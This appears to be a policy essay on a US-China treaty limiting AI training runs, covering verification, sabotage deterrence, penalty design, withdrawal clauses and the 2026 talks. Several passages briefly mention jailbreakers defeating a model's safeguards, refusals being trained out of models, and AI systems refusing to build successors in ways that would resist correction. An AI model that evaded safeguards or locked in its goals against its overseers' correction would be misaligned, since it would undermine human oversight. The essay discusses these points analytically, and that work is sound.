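Jointly held controls would be more even-handed. Chips could be built to stop working unless both governments renewed their permission every week. Either could then halt the other's data centres within a week by withholding permission. An innocent state would lose a few days of computing. But an undeclared cluster would probably contain chips without the control, or with a disabled one, so withholding permission would shut down the violator's declared data centres while the forbidden run continued. Either state could also use the control in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, so neither would want its hospitals or power grids to depend on these chips.

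### Threatening sabotage

Mild penalties may have little effect on a state that expects to dominate the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would respond to a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage, whether or not a treaty existed. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. The paper also favours building data centres far from cities, so that strikes would kill fewer people.

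Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, which an AI race may not allow. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the strike. With D = 100 and I = 1, the prize must be worth more than 12 if the strike succeeds 90% of the time, but more than 910 if it succeeds 10% of the time. Weapons that survive a first strike therefore keep the peace. The paper assumes that a state with artificial general intelligence under its control would dominate its rival completely, leaving the loser nothing to retaliate with. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that MAIM doesn't rest on retaliation. The attack has to come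 before the rival succeeds, so everything depends on recognising the danger in time.

Hendrycks and his co-authors would set the threshold for sabotage at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human help. David Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that a project at that stage might be days or weeks from superintelligence. He also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a state can approach any threshold in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

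Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has taken down the US power grid, even though the threshold is unclear. But everybody would notice a blackout immediately, while automation in a laboratory can rise from 60% to 70% of the work without anyone outside knowing, so the comparison doesn't answer Wildeford and Delaney. Arnold points out that DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials of two American administrations in January 2025, even though the US had watched Chinese AI closely for years.

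Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. According to Abecassis, the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a training run and the rest kept working, a 100-day run would take 112 days. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never halted them. Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's data centres are too large and hot to hide underground, and that their supply chains are fragile enough to block for months or years. Both claims may be much less true of ten smaller sites than of a single giant one.

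RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state threatened with an attack on its AI project may as well defy the threat, because it would lose the project by giving in anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defiance takes money and time even if no attack comes, because the state has to protect its data centres, and that doing so would reveal its hostile intentions. But ordinary security against thieves looks much the same. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the US commit itself to specific penalties, such as sanctions, for stealing its models or attacking its AI infrastructure. Those penalties would be sensible protection against criminals and spies, but they would also discourage the attacks on which MAIM depends.

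Wildeford and Delaney expect fear of escalation to make the threat hard to believe. The US declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war, and American leaders could count on that. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This is a fair reply to someone who assumes that the alternative is peace, but it doesn't show that announcing the threat makes war less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the higher nuclear risk.

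They also expect deterrence to be temporary. Ideas would survive a missile strike on the chips, and better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites would in time make large data centres unnecessary. Meanwhile, AI systems would find and repair the flaws that saboteurs use. Once a project is safe from hackers and spies, its rivals can threaten it only with missiles, and they might strike the wrong building. Hendrycks and Khoja accept a time limit, since they want MAIM to hold only for some years while states build a system they can verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think deterrence might give states time to cooperate, unless the hostility it causes makes cooperation impossible.

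Some RAND researchers propose making a rival's success less dangerous instead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the US to develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, though they don't propose slowing AI down. Resilience would still help a treaty. If it cut the value of a successful breakout in Gan's game from 3.2 to 2.8, the chance of detection needed to deter one would fall from 32% to 17%, without any new threat.

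### How harsh a penalty states would accept

A severe penalty can make up for weak monitoring, but an honest state may refuse to join a treaty if it could suffer that penalty by mistake. Suppose that each state values the treaty at 2 more than racing, and undetected cheating at 5 more than complying. Inspectors catch cheating 20% of the time. A state caught cheating loses the treaty's benefits and suffers a penalty P, and an honest state suffers P by mistake with probability f.

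If an honest state that goes unpunished has a payoff of 0, a cheat's expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × (2 + P), and an honest state's is −fP. Complying is therefore better than cheating if P is at least 3.6/(0.2 − f). Joining is better than racing only if P is at most 2/f.

| Chance that an honest state is punished (f) | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty an honest state would risk |
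|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | No limit |
| 2% | 20 | 100 |
| 5% | 24 | 40 |
| 8% | 30 | 25 |

At 8%, no penalty would deter cheating and still leave the treaty worth joining. With better monitoring, the problem would be much easier to solve. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a penalty of about 3.6 would be enough. The harm from a war between nuclear powers would probably be far above 100 on this scale, so even a 2% chance of starting one by mistake would keep both states out of the treaty.

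Harsh penalties may also lead to more false accusations. If a finding of guilt allowed the US to bomb Chinese data centres, an American government that wanted them destroyed would have a motive to exaggerate its evidence. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to prevent this by requiring a state that uses sabotage or force to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, and other members promise not to retaliate if it was justified. But the attacker and its victim would both be on the Council, and they seem very unlikely to agree that the attack was justified.

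The draft also permits attacks, its harshest response, on states that never joined. This may persuade smaller countries to join, but it can't persuade the US and China, because the treaty won't exist unless they agree to it.

Graduated penalties ease the conflict by requiring more evidence for harsher steps. In the 8% case, inspectors could carry out a second, independent inspection before any severe penalty. If it confirmed 90% of true findings and a quarter of false ones, the chance of punishing a cheat would fall from 20% to 18%, but the chance of punishing an honest state would fall from 8% to 2%. Any penalty between about 23 and 100 would then deter cheating without keeping honest states out.

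Scher and colleagues' sequence runs roughly from questions to inspections, extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions. It permits sabotage or force only as a last resort or in an emergency. MAIM's escalation ladder starts with covert damage, which is a poor warning if the victim takes it for a hardware fault. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, but they also want early attacks to communicate rising discomfort, which they can't do unless the victim knows who is responsible.

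A slow escalation process gives a violator time to finish the training run. Five steps of two weeks each take ten weeks, which is tolerable if the response window is a year but useless if it is a month. The steps that stop further work therefore have to come first, before anyone has proved a violation.

### An undeclared cluster

Suppose inspectors following a gap in a cooling company's records find 2,000 H100s in a warehouse near Chengdu. Electricity bills show the chips have been busy for 60 days. The owner says they were rendering films. The cluster breaks the declaration rule in MIRI's draft whatever it was used for, but it may or may not have trained a model.

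The US knows how many chips there are and how long they ran, so it can calculate that they could have done about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. It doesn't know whether they did, whether anyone has already moved a model elsewhere, or whether there are other warehouses. China would deny involvement whether it was hiding a state project or hearing about the cluster for the first time. If it is innocent, it fears that the US will use the discovery as an excuse to restart the race or attack its declared data centres. It may also worry that inspectors will discover a military customer or how the chips were smuggled in.

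Suppose the US government puts the chance of forbidden training at 40%. Inspectors can check whether the chips have the fast connections that large training runs need. If 80% of secret training clusters would have these connections and 20% of other clusters would, finding them raises the probability to 73%, and not finding them lowers it to 14%. Neither result would justify restarting the race, but the first would justify suspending chip shipments.

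| Time | Step agreed in advance | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | China cuts the cluster's power and network links, and inspectors from both countries seal the building | More training, copying or erased records |
| First three days | A joint team checks the connections and storage, and interviews staff privately | A wrong conclusion from chip counts alone |
| Two weeks | If the owner's account holds up, it pays a fine and registers the chips, and the US closes the case | Lasting punishment of an innocent state |
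| On refusal, or evidence of training | The US stops chip shipments and rented computing, then asks for a second inspection before going further | A cheat that gains by delay |

Sealing a suspected data centre should not require a vote or imply guilt. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 2,000 H100s cost about $62 million. If they last four years, leaving them idle for two weeks wastes about $600,000, which an honest government can afford. Refusing to switch off the power is harder to explain innocently than refusing to let inspectors read files, which may hold unrelated secrets. Iraq's behaviour showed that refusing access to files is weak evidence of a violation.

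The US can make waiting less risky by keeping a research team and a stock of chips ready to restart training. China could mistake this for the restart itself, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand on how much preparation the treaty allows.

Sealing the warehouse can't recover a model that has already been moved elsewhere. How much this matters depends on when the model was trained. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about two and a half times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and in the treaty's first month the resulting model would probably still be behind the best American ones. If training efficiency had tripled every year, the same warehouse two years later could have produced a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the treaty's start, more than Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5.

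## Making promises that outlast a shift in power or a new government

Two years is long enough for a government to change its mind or lose an election. A US president who signs a limit on training runs can speak for the current administration, but Chinese leaders have to judge what the US will do later, perhaps with much stronger AI and a different president. American leaders have the same problem with Chinese promises.

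*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the US could convince other countries that it would never use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. The paper calls such a threat trampling. Countries that doubt this promise may attack before the US gets the advantage. The promise concerns the use of powerful AI, whereas a treaty would limit its training, but the same two difficulties apply to both.

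### Later strength and later intentions

One difficulty is the shift in power that Powell describes. A penalty large enough to keep a state to its promise today may seem trivial once AI has made that state much richer and stronger.

A state that promises to limit training runs may also change its intentions later. Elections and appointments change who decides, and the prospect of dominance may change what the same people want. Standard models in game theory assume instead that a state's "type", meaning what it privately wants, stays the same.

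In one of Patell and Guest's models, China can start a war early, which costs it c, or trust the American promise. If the US later turns aggressive and tramples it, China loses V. With a probability p that this happens, China does better to wait if

p ≤ c/V.

Suppose that war would do China 10 units of harm and losing its sovereignty would do 100. It will then tolerate up to a 10% risk of losing its sovereignty before it prefers war. If each presidential election has a 5% chance of producing an aggressive government, the risk is just under 10% over two elections and 14% over three, so a promise could reassure China for eight years but not for twelve.

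The formula assumes that an aggressive government would break the promise. Patell and Guest apply it to a case in which the penalty is already large enough to deter such a government, so a change of intentions should matter only if the new government wants dominance so much that the penalty no longer deters it. A large enough penalty would therefore solve both problems, but it is hard to find one.

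### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest discuss four kinds of costly signal, using Kai Quek's classification. To compare them, suppose a war would reduce the US's payoff by 10, an aggressive US would gain 50 from dominating its rivals, and a restrained US would gain nothing from doing so.

A state ties its hands when it makes a promise that it would suffer for breaking. The president could vow publicly to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would then lose face by breaking the vow. To restrain an aggressive government, the loss has to be at least 50. But voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the US benefits, and a country that dominates the others may not care about its reputation abroad. Patell and Guest think such a country would still lose something, because ruling as a hated tyrant is less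 pleasant than leading the world in prosperity, but they doubt the loss would be enough to restrain it.

A government can try to signal restraint through sunk costs, which it pays immediately regardless of what happens later. For example, the US could spend heavily on research into making AI systems reliably respect sovereignty. A restrained government would pay up to 10 for a signal that prevented a war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, since it would avoid the war and also gain 50 later. The spending therefore wouldn't show which kind of government was making it, because an aggressive government would match any amount a restrained one would pay. This research is an even weaker signal because developers want obedient models anyway.

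Installment costs come due later, again regardless of what the state does. Funding the same research every year would be an example, but an aggressive government would keep paying until it was ready to strike. A state preparing a breakout would likewise keep paying for treaty inspectors until it was ready. Scrapping a half-built data centre is different because it also delays the breakout.

A state pays reducible costs at the start and recovers them if it keeps its word. The US could deposit valuable AI chips with a third country on those terms. This doesn't depend on anyone being angry if the US breaks its word, but the deposit would still have to be worth at least 50.

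These signals mostly can't reveal which kind of government the US has, because tied hands and reducible costs work by making both kinds behave alike. They can distinguish the two only if the penalty is at least 60 and the aggressive government would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. That government would then refuse to make the promise. Its refusal would show its rival which kind of government it faces, but the rival would then attack, so the signal wouldn't prevent war.

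### Taking the option away

A state could instead make itself unable to exploit an advantage, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The US might build only AI systems that can't design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that could do these things but would refuse to, even on their operators' orders. A rival that was certain of the guarantee would have no reason to fear these systems.

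Nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably refuse military work, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival would also have to check that there were no undeclared systems, as it would with training runs. Even a system that refused all military work could invent something useful to an army while doing ordinary research, so a complete guarantee might require giving up much beneficial science.

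The system might also help build a successor that lacks the guarantee. Each generation could refuse to help unless the next one kept the guarantee, but that would make it very hard to change. The people responsible for a model need to be able to correct its goals, and a method that permanently locks in respect for sovereignty could also lock in malicious goals.

### Steps available now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures that the US could begin without a technical breakthrough. Private assurances are easy to give, but regular talks give other governments repeated evidence of what American officials want, which helps if those governments fear that US intentions are changing. The US could appoint officials with a record of restraint. It could also have developers write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how models should behave, and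 require a public process for removing that provision.

Congress could demand a say before any first strike, nuclear or not, but the requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week. An AI-run cyberattack might involve no service members and end within an afternoon. The rules on covert action also have gaps, because the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances.

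Another proposal would stop the defence secretary from restricting reports on secret AI-derived weapons to a handful of members of Congress. More oversight might reassure rivals, but announcing the rule would suggest that such weapons were on the way. These measures could also help a training treaty. A law requiring the president to consult Congress before approving a forbidden run would make a secret state project harder to authorise, though it would do little to prevent one the president didn't know about.

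### Mechanisms that need new technology

With an escrow, a third party holds assets that the US forfeits if it breaks its word. If the US got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its word. Patell and Guest therefore suggest housing American AI chips in a country that the US doesn't control and letting American companies use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the US broke its word.

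The escrowed chips may be worth too little, because a state could gain far more by breaking its promise. At $30,000 each, a million H100s are worth $30 billion. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so an advantage worth even 1% of that would make up for losing the chips in about five weeks. A state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also take the chips back by force, unless the host destroyed them first. An escrow seems better suited to a training limit, since chips held abroad also can't be used for a secret run at home.

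Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and rivals would need to know that nobody had removed the restriction. Each side would also have a reason to propose conditions it secretly knew how to fool. A weapon that switches off inside a rival's borders would be easier to agree on, because it only has to detect its own location.

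Automatic degradation would disable a state's own assets when sensors detected a violation. For example, a switch might cut the power to important US military data centres after an American first strike. Under a limit on training runs, chips could lock themselves when a monitor recorded a forbidden run. But a false alarm would penalise an honest state before anyone could investigate. A rival could also forge the signal, and the US could build new systems without the switch.

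Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the US would accept any of these three mechanisms today, and they are not sure it should.

### When restraint can reassure

If a rival is convinced that the US will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, Patell and Guest don't expect their measures to reassure that rival completely. A great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs might still make the promise credible. They consider restraint more promising if rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the US will get it and whether the US would use it against them.

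This uncertainty can have a large effect. Suppose that China puts each of the three at 60%. The chance that all are true is then about 22%, more than the 10% it would tolerate in the earlier example. To reach 10%, American restraint would have to lower only the last figure, from 60% to 27%. If China were certain of the other two, restraint would have to lower the last figure to 10%. A verified training limit would make the US less likely to gain such an advantage, so a weaker promise about how it would use AI might be enough.

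The promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs reassurance only until then.

### What a president can sign

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Presidents can also make executive agreements, either with majority approval from both houses of Congress or on their own authority. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was even less formal. The Obama administration treated it as a set of political commitments and never asked the Senate to approve it.

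Thirty-four senators can block an AI treaty. A president could instead make an executive agreement within days, but the next president could abandon it just as quickly. The US has left the Paris climate agreement twice and rejoined it once as the presidency changed hands.

A Senate vote to approve a treaty is some evidence that future governments will support it, because the required two-thirds majority usually includes members of both parties. New START passed with 71 votes in 2010, 13 of them Republican. But Senate approval doesn't stop a president from leaving a treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without a Senate vote. When senators challenged President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case without settling who had the power to end it. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two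 thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested that law.

A domestic statute may protect a training limit as well as ratification would. If federal law made unauthorised runs a crime, American companies would remain bound until Congress repealed the law, even if the president lost interest. A hostile president could decline to enforce it, but companies and their employees would still risk prosecution under the next president.

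### Who enforces the promise in China

China has no elections that could suddenly bring an opposition party to power. But no court or legislature can hold the Communist Party leadership to a treaty it no longer wants, and foreigners learn little about disagreements among the leaders.

A treaty that relied on independent national regulators would fit badly with China's system, where regulators answer to ministries and the Party. China has tended to enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow political priorities. A regulator might overlook a training run that a company had slightly under-reported because the company was important to national policy, and then find it harder to object to the next one.

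Local officials may also have reasons to disobey Beijing. They gain from growth and investment, and those in a province with a successful AI company might warn the company about inspections or let it delay them. During the 2013 to 2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Compliance improved after Beijing bypassed local governments and sent its own inspection teams.

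That episode suggests putting both central and foreign inspectors in the data centres, and holding Beijing responsible for what its provinces and companies do. There is a precedent in China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA inspects facilities alongside Chinese agencies that are technically competent but not politically independent. Central control is less reassuring if Beijing itself decides to cheat, because the officials who can discipline a province can also tell it to keep quiet.

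### A company revises its pledge

Companies also change their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

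The original pledge may still have been sincere. A company that pauses alone is like a state that holds back while its rival races, and it is more tempted to change its policy as competitors get closer. Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it without anyone else's consent.

An agreement that also bound the competitors would remove this reason for changing course. Someone other than the company would need to judge whether the conditions for pausing were met, because a phrase like "significant lead" leaves much room for interpretation. Governments that reserve a similar judgement for themselves will also be tempted to interpret the conditions in their own favour.

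### How five agreements ended

Most arms treaties allow a member to leave after giving notice. When a treaty collapses after a member leaves this way, it may have already failed before the member gave notice. One test of whether the withdrawal clause caused the collapse is whether the treaty would have lasted much longer without it.

| Agreement | How it ended or lost a member | Notice required | What had changed beforehand |
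|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | The US withdrew in 2002 | Six months | The US wanted defences that the treaty banned |
| INF Treaty | The US withdrew in 2019 | Six months | The US had accused Russia of violations since 2014 |
| Iran nuclear deal | The US left in 2018 | None | A president who opposed the deal had taken office |
| NPT | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 | Three months | North Korea had obstructed inspectors |
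| New START | It expired in February 2026 | None, because it had a fixed end | Inspections had stopped and Russia had suspended its participation |

The exit clause mattered most in the case of the ABM Treaty, which allowed withdrawal if extraordinary events had jeopardised a country's "supreme interests". Finke quotes President Bush's explanation that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states. Russia wanted to keep the treaty. Without the clause, the US would have had to negotiate changes or openly break the treaty, and either might have taken longer. Still, the US withdrew because its aims had changed, and the clause made withdrawing easy.

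The United States used the INF Treaty's withdrawal clause years after the treaty had failed, though American officials also wanted to be free to match China, which the treaty had never restricted.

The Iran deal had no ordinary withdrawal clause, so an exit clause can't have caused its failure. The US left while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. The deal contained an unusual penalty, which Patell and Guest compare to automatic degradation. If a member reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back, whereas under the consensus rule in MIRI's draft a veto could protect a violator. France, Germany and Britain used this procedure against Iran in 2025, but it gave Iran nothing comparable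 to use against the US.

The NPT, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, requires three months' notice of withdrawal (Finke mistakenly says six). North Korea suspended its first withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect, and in 2003 claimed that it therefore owed only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006, and many countries still don't recognise its withdrawal. Although the withdrawal clause hardly caused North Korea's nuclear ambitions, leaving let it claim a legal right to keep what it had learned and built as a member. An AI treaty could reduce this danger by keeping chips and facilities acquired under it open to inspection after a member leaves.

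### The end of New START

New START limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia also stopped sending the data the treaty required.

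Before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the US did the same. President Trump didn't take up the offer and said he wanted an agreement that included China. There were reports of an informal six-month extension, but the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) quotes Putin's spokesman as saying such an arrangement was hard to imagine.

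The treaty's verification had plainly failed before it expired, but by both governments' accounts its limits had held. Because the treaty had a fixed end date, the limits ended without the US having to choose withdrawal. They might not have lasted much longer without that date, since Trump called the treaty a bad deal. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, as saying that an extension would not have benefited the US even if it had been legally possible.

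Nothing had replaced it by late November. Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. An AI treaty that expired after the balance of power had changed could face the same dispute over which countries must be included.

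### Deciding when a limit has done its job

Finke examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one. None sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

More than most treaties, a limit on training runs needs conditions for raising it, because many of its supporters want AI development to continue once it is safe. Finke calls these relaxation conditions. He wants them to track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom and have worked before, and he gives the most weight to the first.

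A treaty limiting AI training runs could end on a fixed date, which is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the last year preparing for a race. It could instead end after a period without AI accidents. That would be weak evidence that the danger had passed, because the limit may have prevented accidents, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident. Governments could also wait to end the treaty until they had created a joint AI project, but any country whose membership was essential could block the end of the treaty by refusing to join.

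The remaining option is to measure preparedness. An expert council might decide whether researchers could control stronger systems, or the treaty might require that a model resist attempts to misuse it. Finke's example shows how misleading a test of resistance to misuse can be. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one AI system, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

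Finke therefore recommends deferring the choice. The limits would apply immediately for five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The governments would have to approve these conditions. If they couldn't agree by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

This approach borrows from the ozone convention, which began with research and left binding cuts to a later protocol. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a government that wants to race can make the treaty lapse by rejecting every proposal. Making continuation the default would prevent this, but a government that never wants the limit raised could then veto any increase.

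### Four months' notice

Finke would let a country withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He imagines a state outside the treaty that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it, so he bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. He cites a study of 86 international agreements in which 28% had notice periods of four months or less. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

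His reasoning addresses how to protect members from an outsider, but they also need protection from each other. Suppose the US needs six months to reassemble its researchers and resume large runs. If China gives four months' notice and is ready to train on the day it leaves, the US starts two months behind. Secret preparations before the announcement would widen the gap. In Gan's examples, where restarting takes one or two months, four months' notice is enough. The right notice period depends on how prepared the remaining members are. A treaty could let them begin preparing as soon as anyone gives notice.

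Longer notice gives more warning but may keep states from joining. Consider a five-year treaty that is worth 1 a month to a government if it works. If the government thinks it equally likely that an outsider will make the treaty dangerous from the start, at a cost of 10 a month until it can leave, then joining with N months' notice is worth

0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 10 × N = 30 − 5N.

The government will join only if it can leave within six months. But if it sees a 25% chance of such trouble, and would lose 4 a month from it, joining with N months' notice is worth 45 − N, and it could accept even the two years' notice in the Washington Naval Treaty. Japan gave that notice in 1934, so the other powers knew two years ahead when its obligations would end. Two years is longer than any response window in Gan's main example, so a government that feared an outsider would be unlikely to accept it for AI.

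Leaving out the clause would not lock members in completely either. Finke points out that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after some unforeseen and fundamental changes of circumstances, and he thinks a sudden advance by an outside state might qualify. A government that felt trapped could also cheat in secret. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while it built germ weapons, and its rivals got no notice.

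A short notice period won't persuade a state that is determined to cheat to leave openly instead. In Gan's main example, a successful secret breakout is worth more than three times as much as an open return to racing, so a state that wants an advantage has no reason to use the exit clause. The clause is for a government that no longer thinks the treaty is safe. The other parties can accept a fairly short notice period if inspections continue until the last day and they have kept their own ability to restart.

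## Choosing a first step: the US-China talks

By late November 2026, the US and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about accidents. An American official also described a pledge to keep humans in charge of major military action, though the Chinese government described it in much more general terms. The two countries are not negotiating any limit on training runs, let alone the notice period for leaving one.

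### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their public accounts. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that more than two years had passed since Geneva without another official AI dialogue, given how fast AI was developing.

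When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would start a new dialogue on AI, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University describes the earlier Geneva talks as an exchange about diplomacy and science, and cites a Reuters report that trade negotiators now do most of the coordinating. It helps that these negotiators meet often, but their role also means that the AI talks could suffer if the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, collapses.

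After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published its own text. Quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the two nearly match. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese text uses the term AI, while the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because Trump dislikes the usual name. The agreement therefore isn't specifically about systems that far exceed human abilities. The sentence on the channel gives no starting date and doesn't define an incident. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

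It is harder to establish what happened at the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The US had published no account of its own by the following day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the military pledge on television.

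Bessent's wording of the pledge varied within one interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said at one point that humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes, and at another that a human must take part before a major operation is launched. A general who orders an attack in which a swarm of drones picks its own targets would satisfy the second version but not the first. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

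The "minimum guardrails" that some headlines attributed to the summit are weaker still, because a government relying on them would be relying on a remark Trump made in an interview with NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but added that "we didn't get into the definition". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's Foreign Ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

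### Who has offered to slow down

Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. After the September summit, he had also been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These positions don't rule out a hotline, but they are hard to reconcile with a treaty that caps American training runs and sends foreign inspectors to verify compliance.

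Chinese officials sound keener on rules. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready for the dialogue and wanted the United Nations to play a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. But in May he had also spoken of promoting AI's development, and China did not offer in any of these statements to train smaller or fewer models. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators were openly suspicious of the September talks and thought Washington wanted them because it feared losing the race.

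China's enthusiasm for AI governance is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on training. A country that is behind can gain from rules on how others use AI while it catches up, but a cap on training might keep it behind. American officials may suspect that a larger role for the UN is a way to constrain the country in the lead.

The most prominent call for a slower pace came from inside the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

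The companies can admit evaluators without any government's help, although someone has to decide what the evaluators may tell officials. Coordinating the pace is harder because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products, and the US government would probably have to give permission. Even then, only American companies would be slowing down. Global cooperation would require the US and Chinese governments to decide what counts as slowing down, let each other check it, and agree on what happens if someone cheats. Amodei's first proposal is feasible now partly because it doesn't require the governments to settle these questions first.

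### What the chip rules reveal

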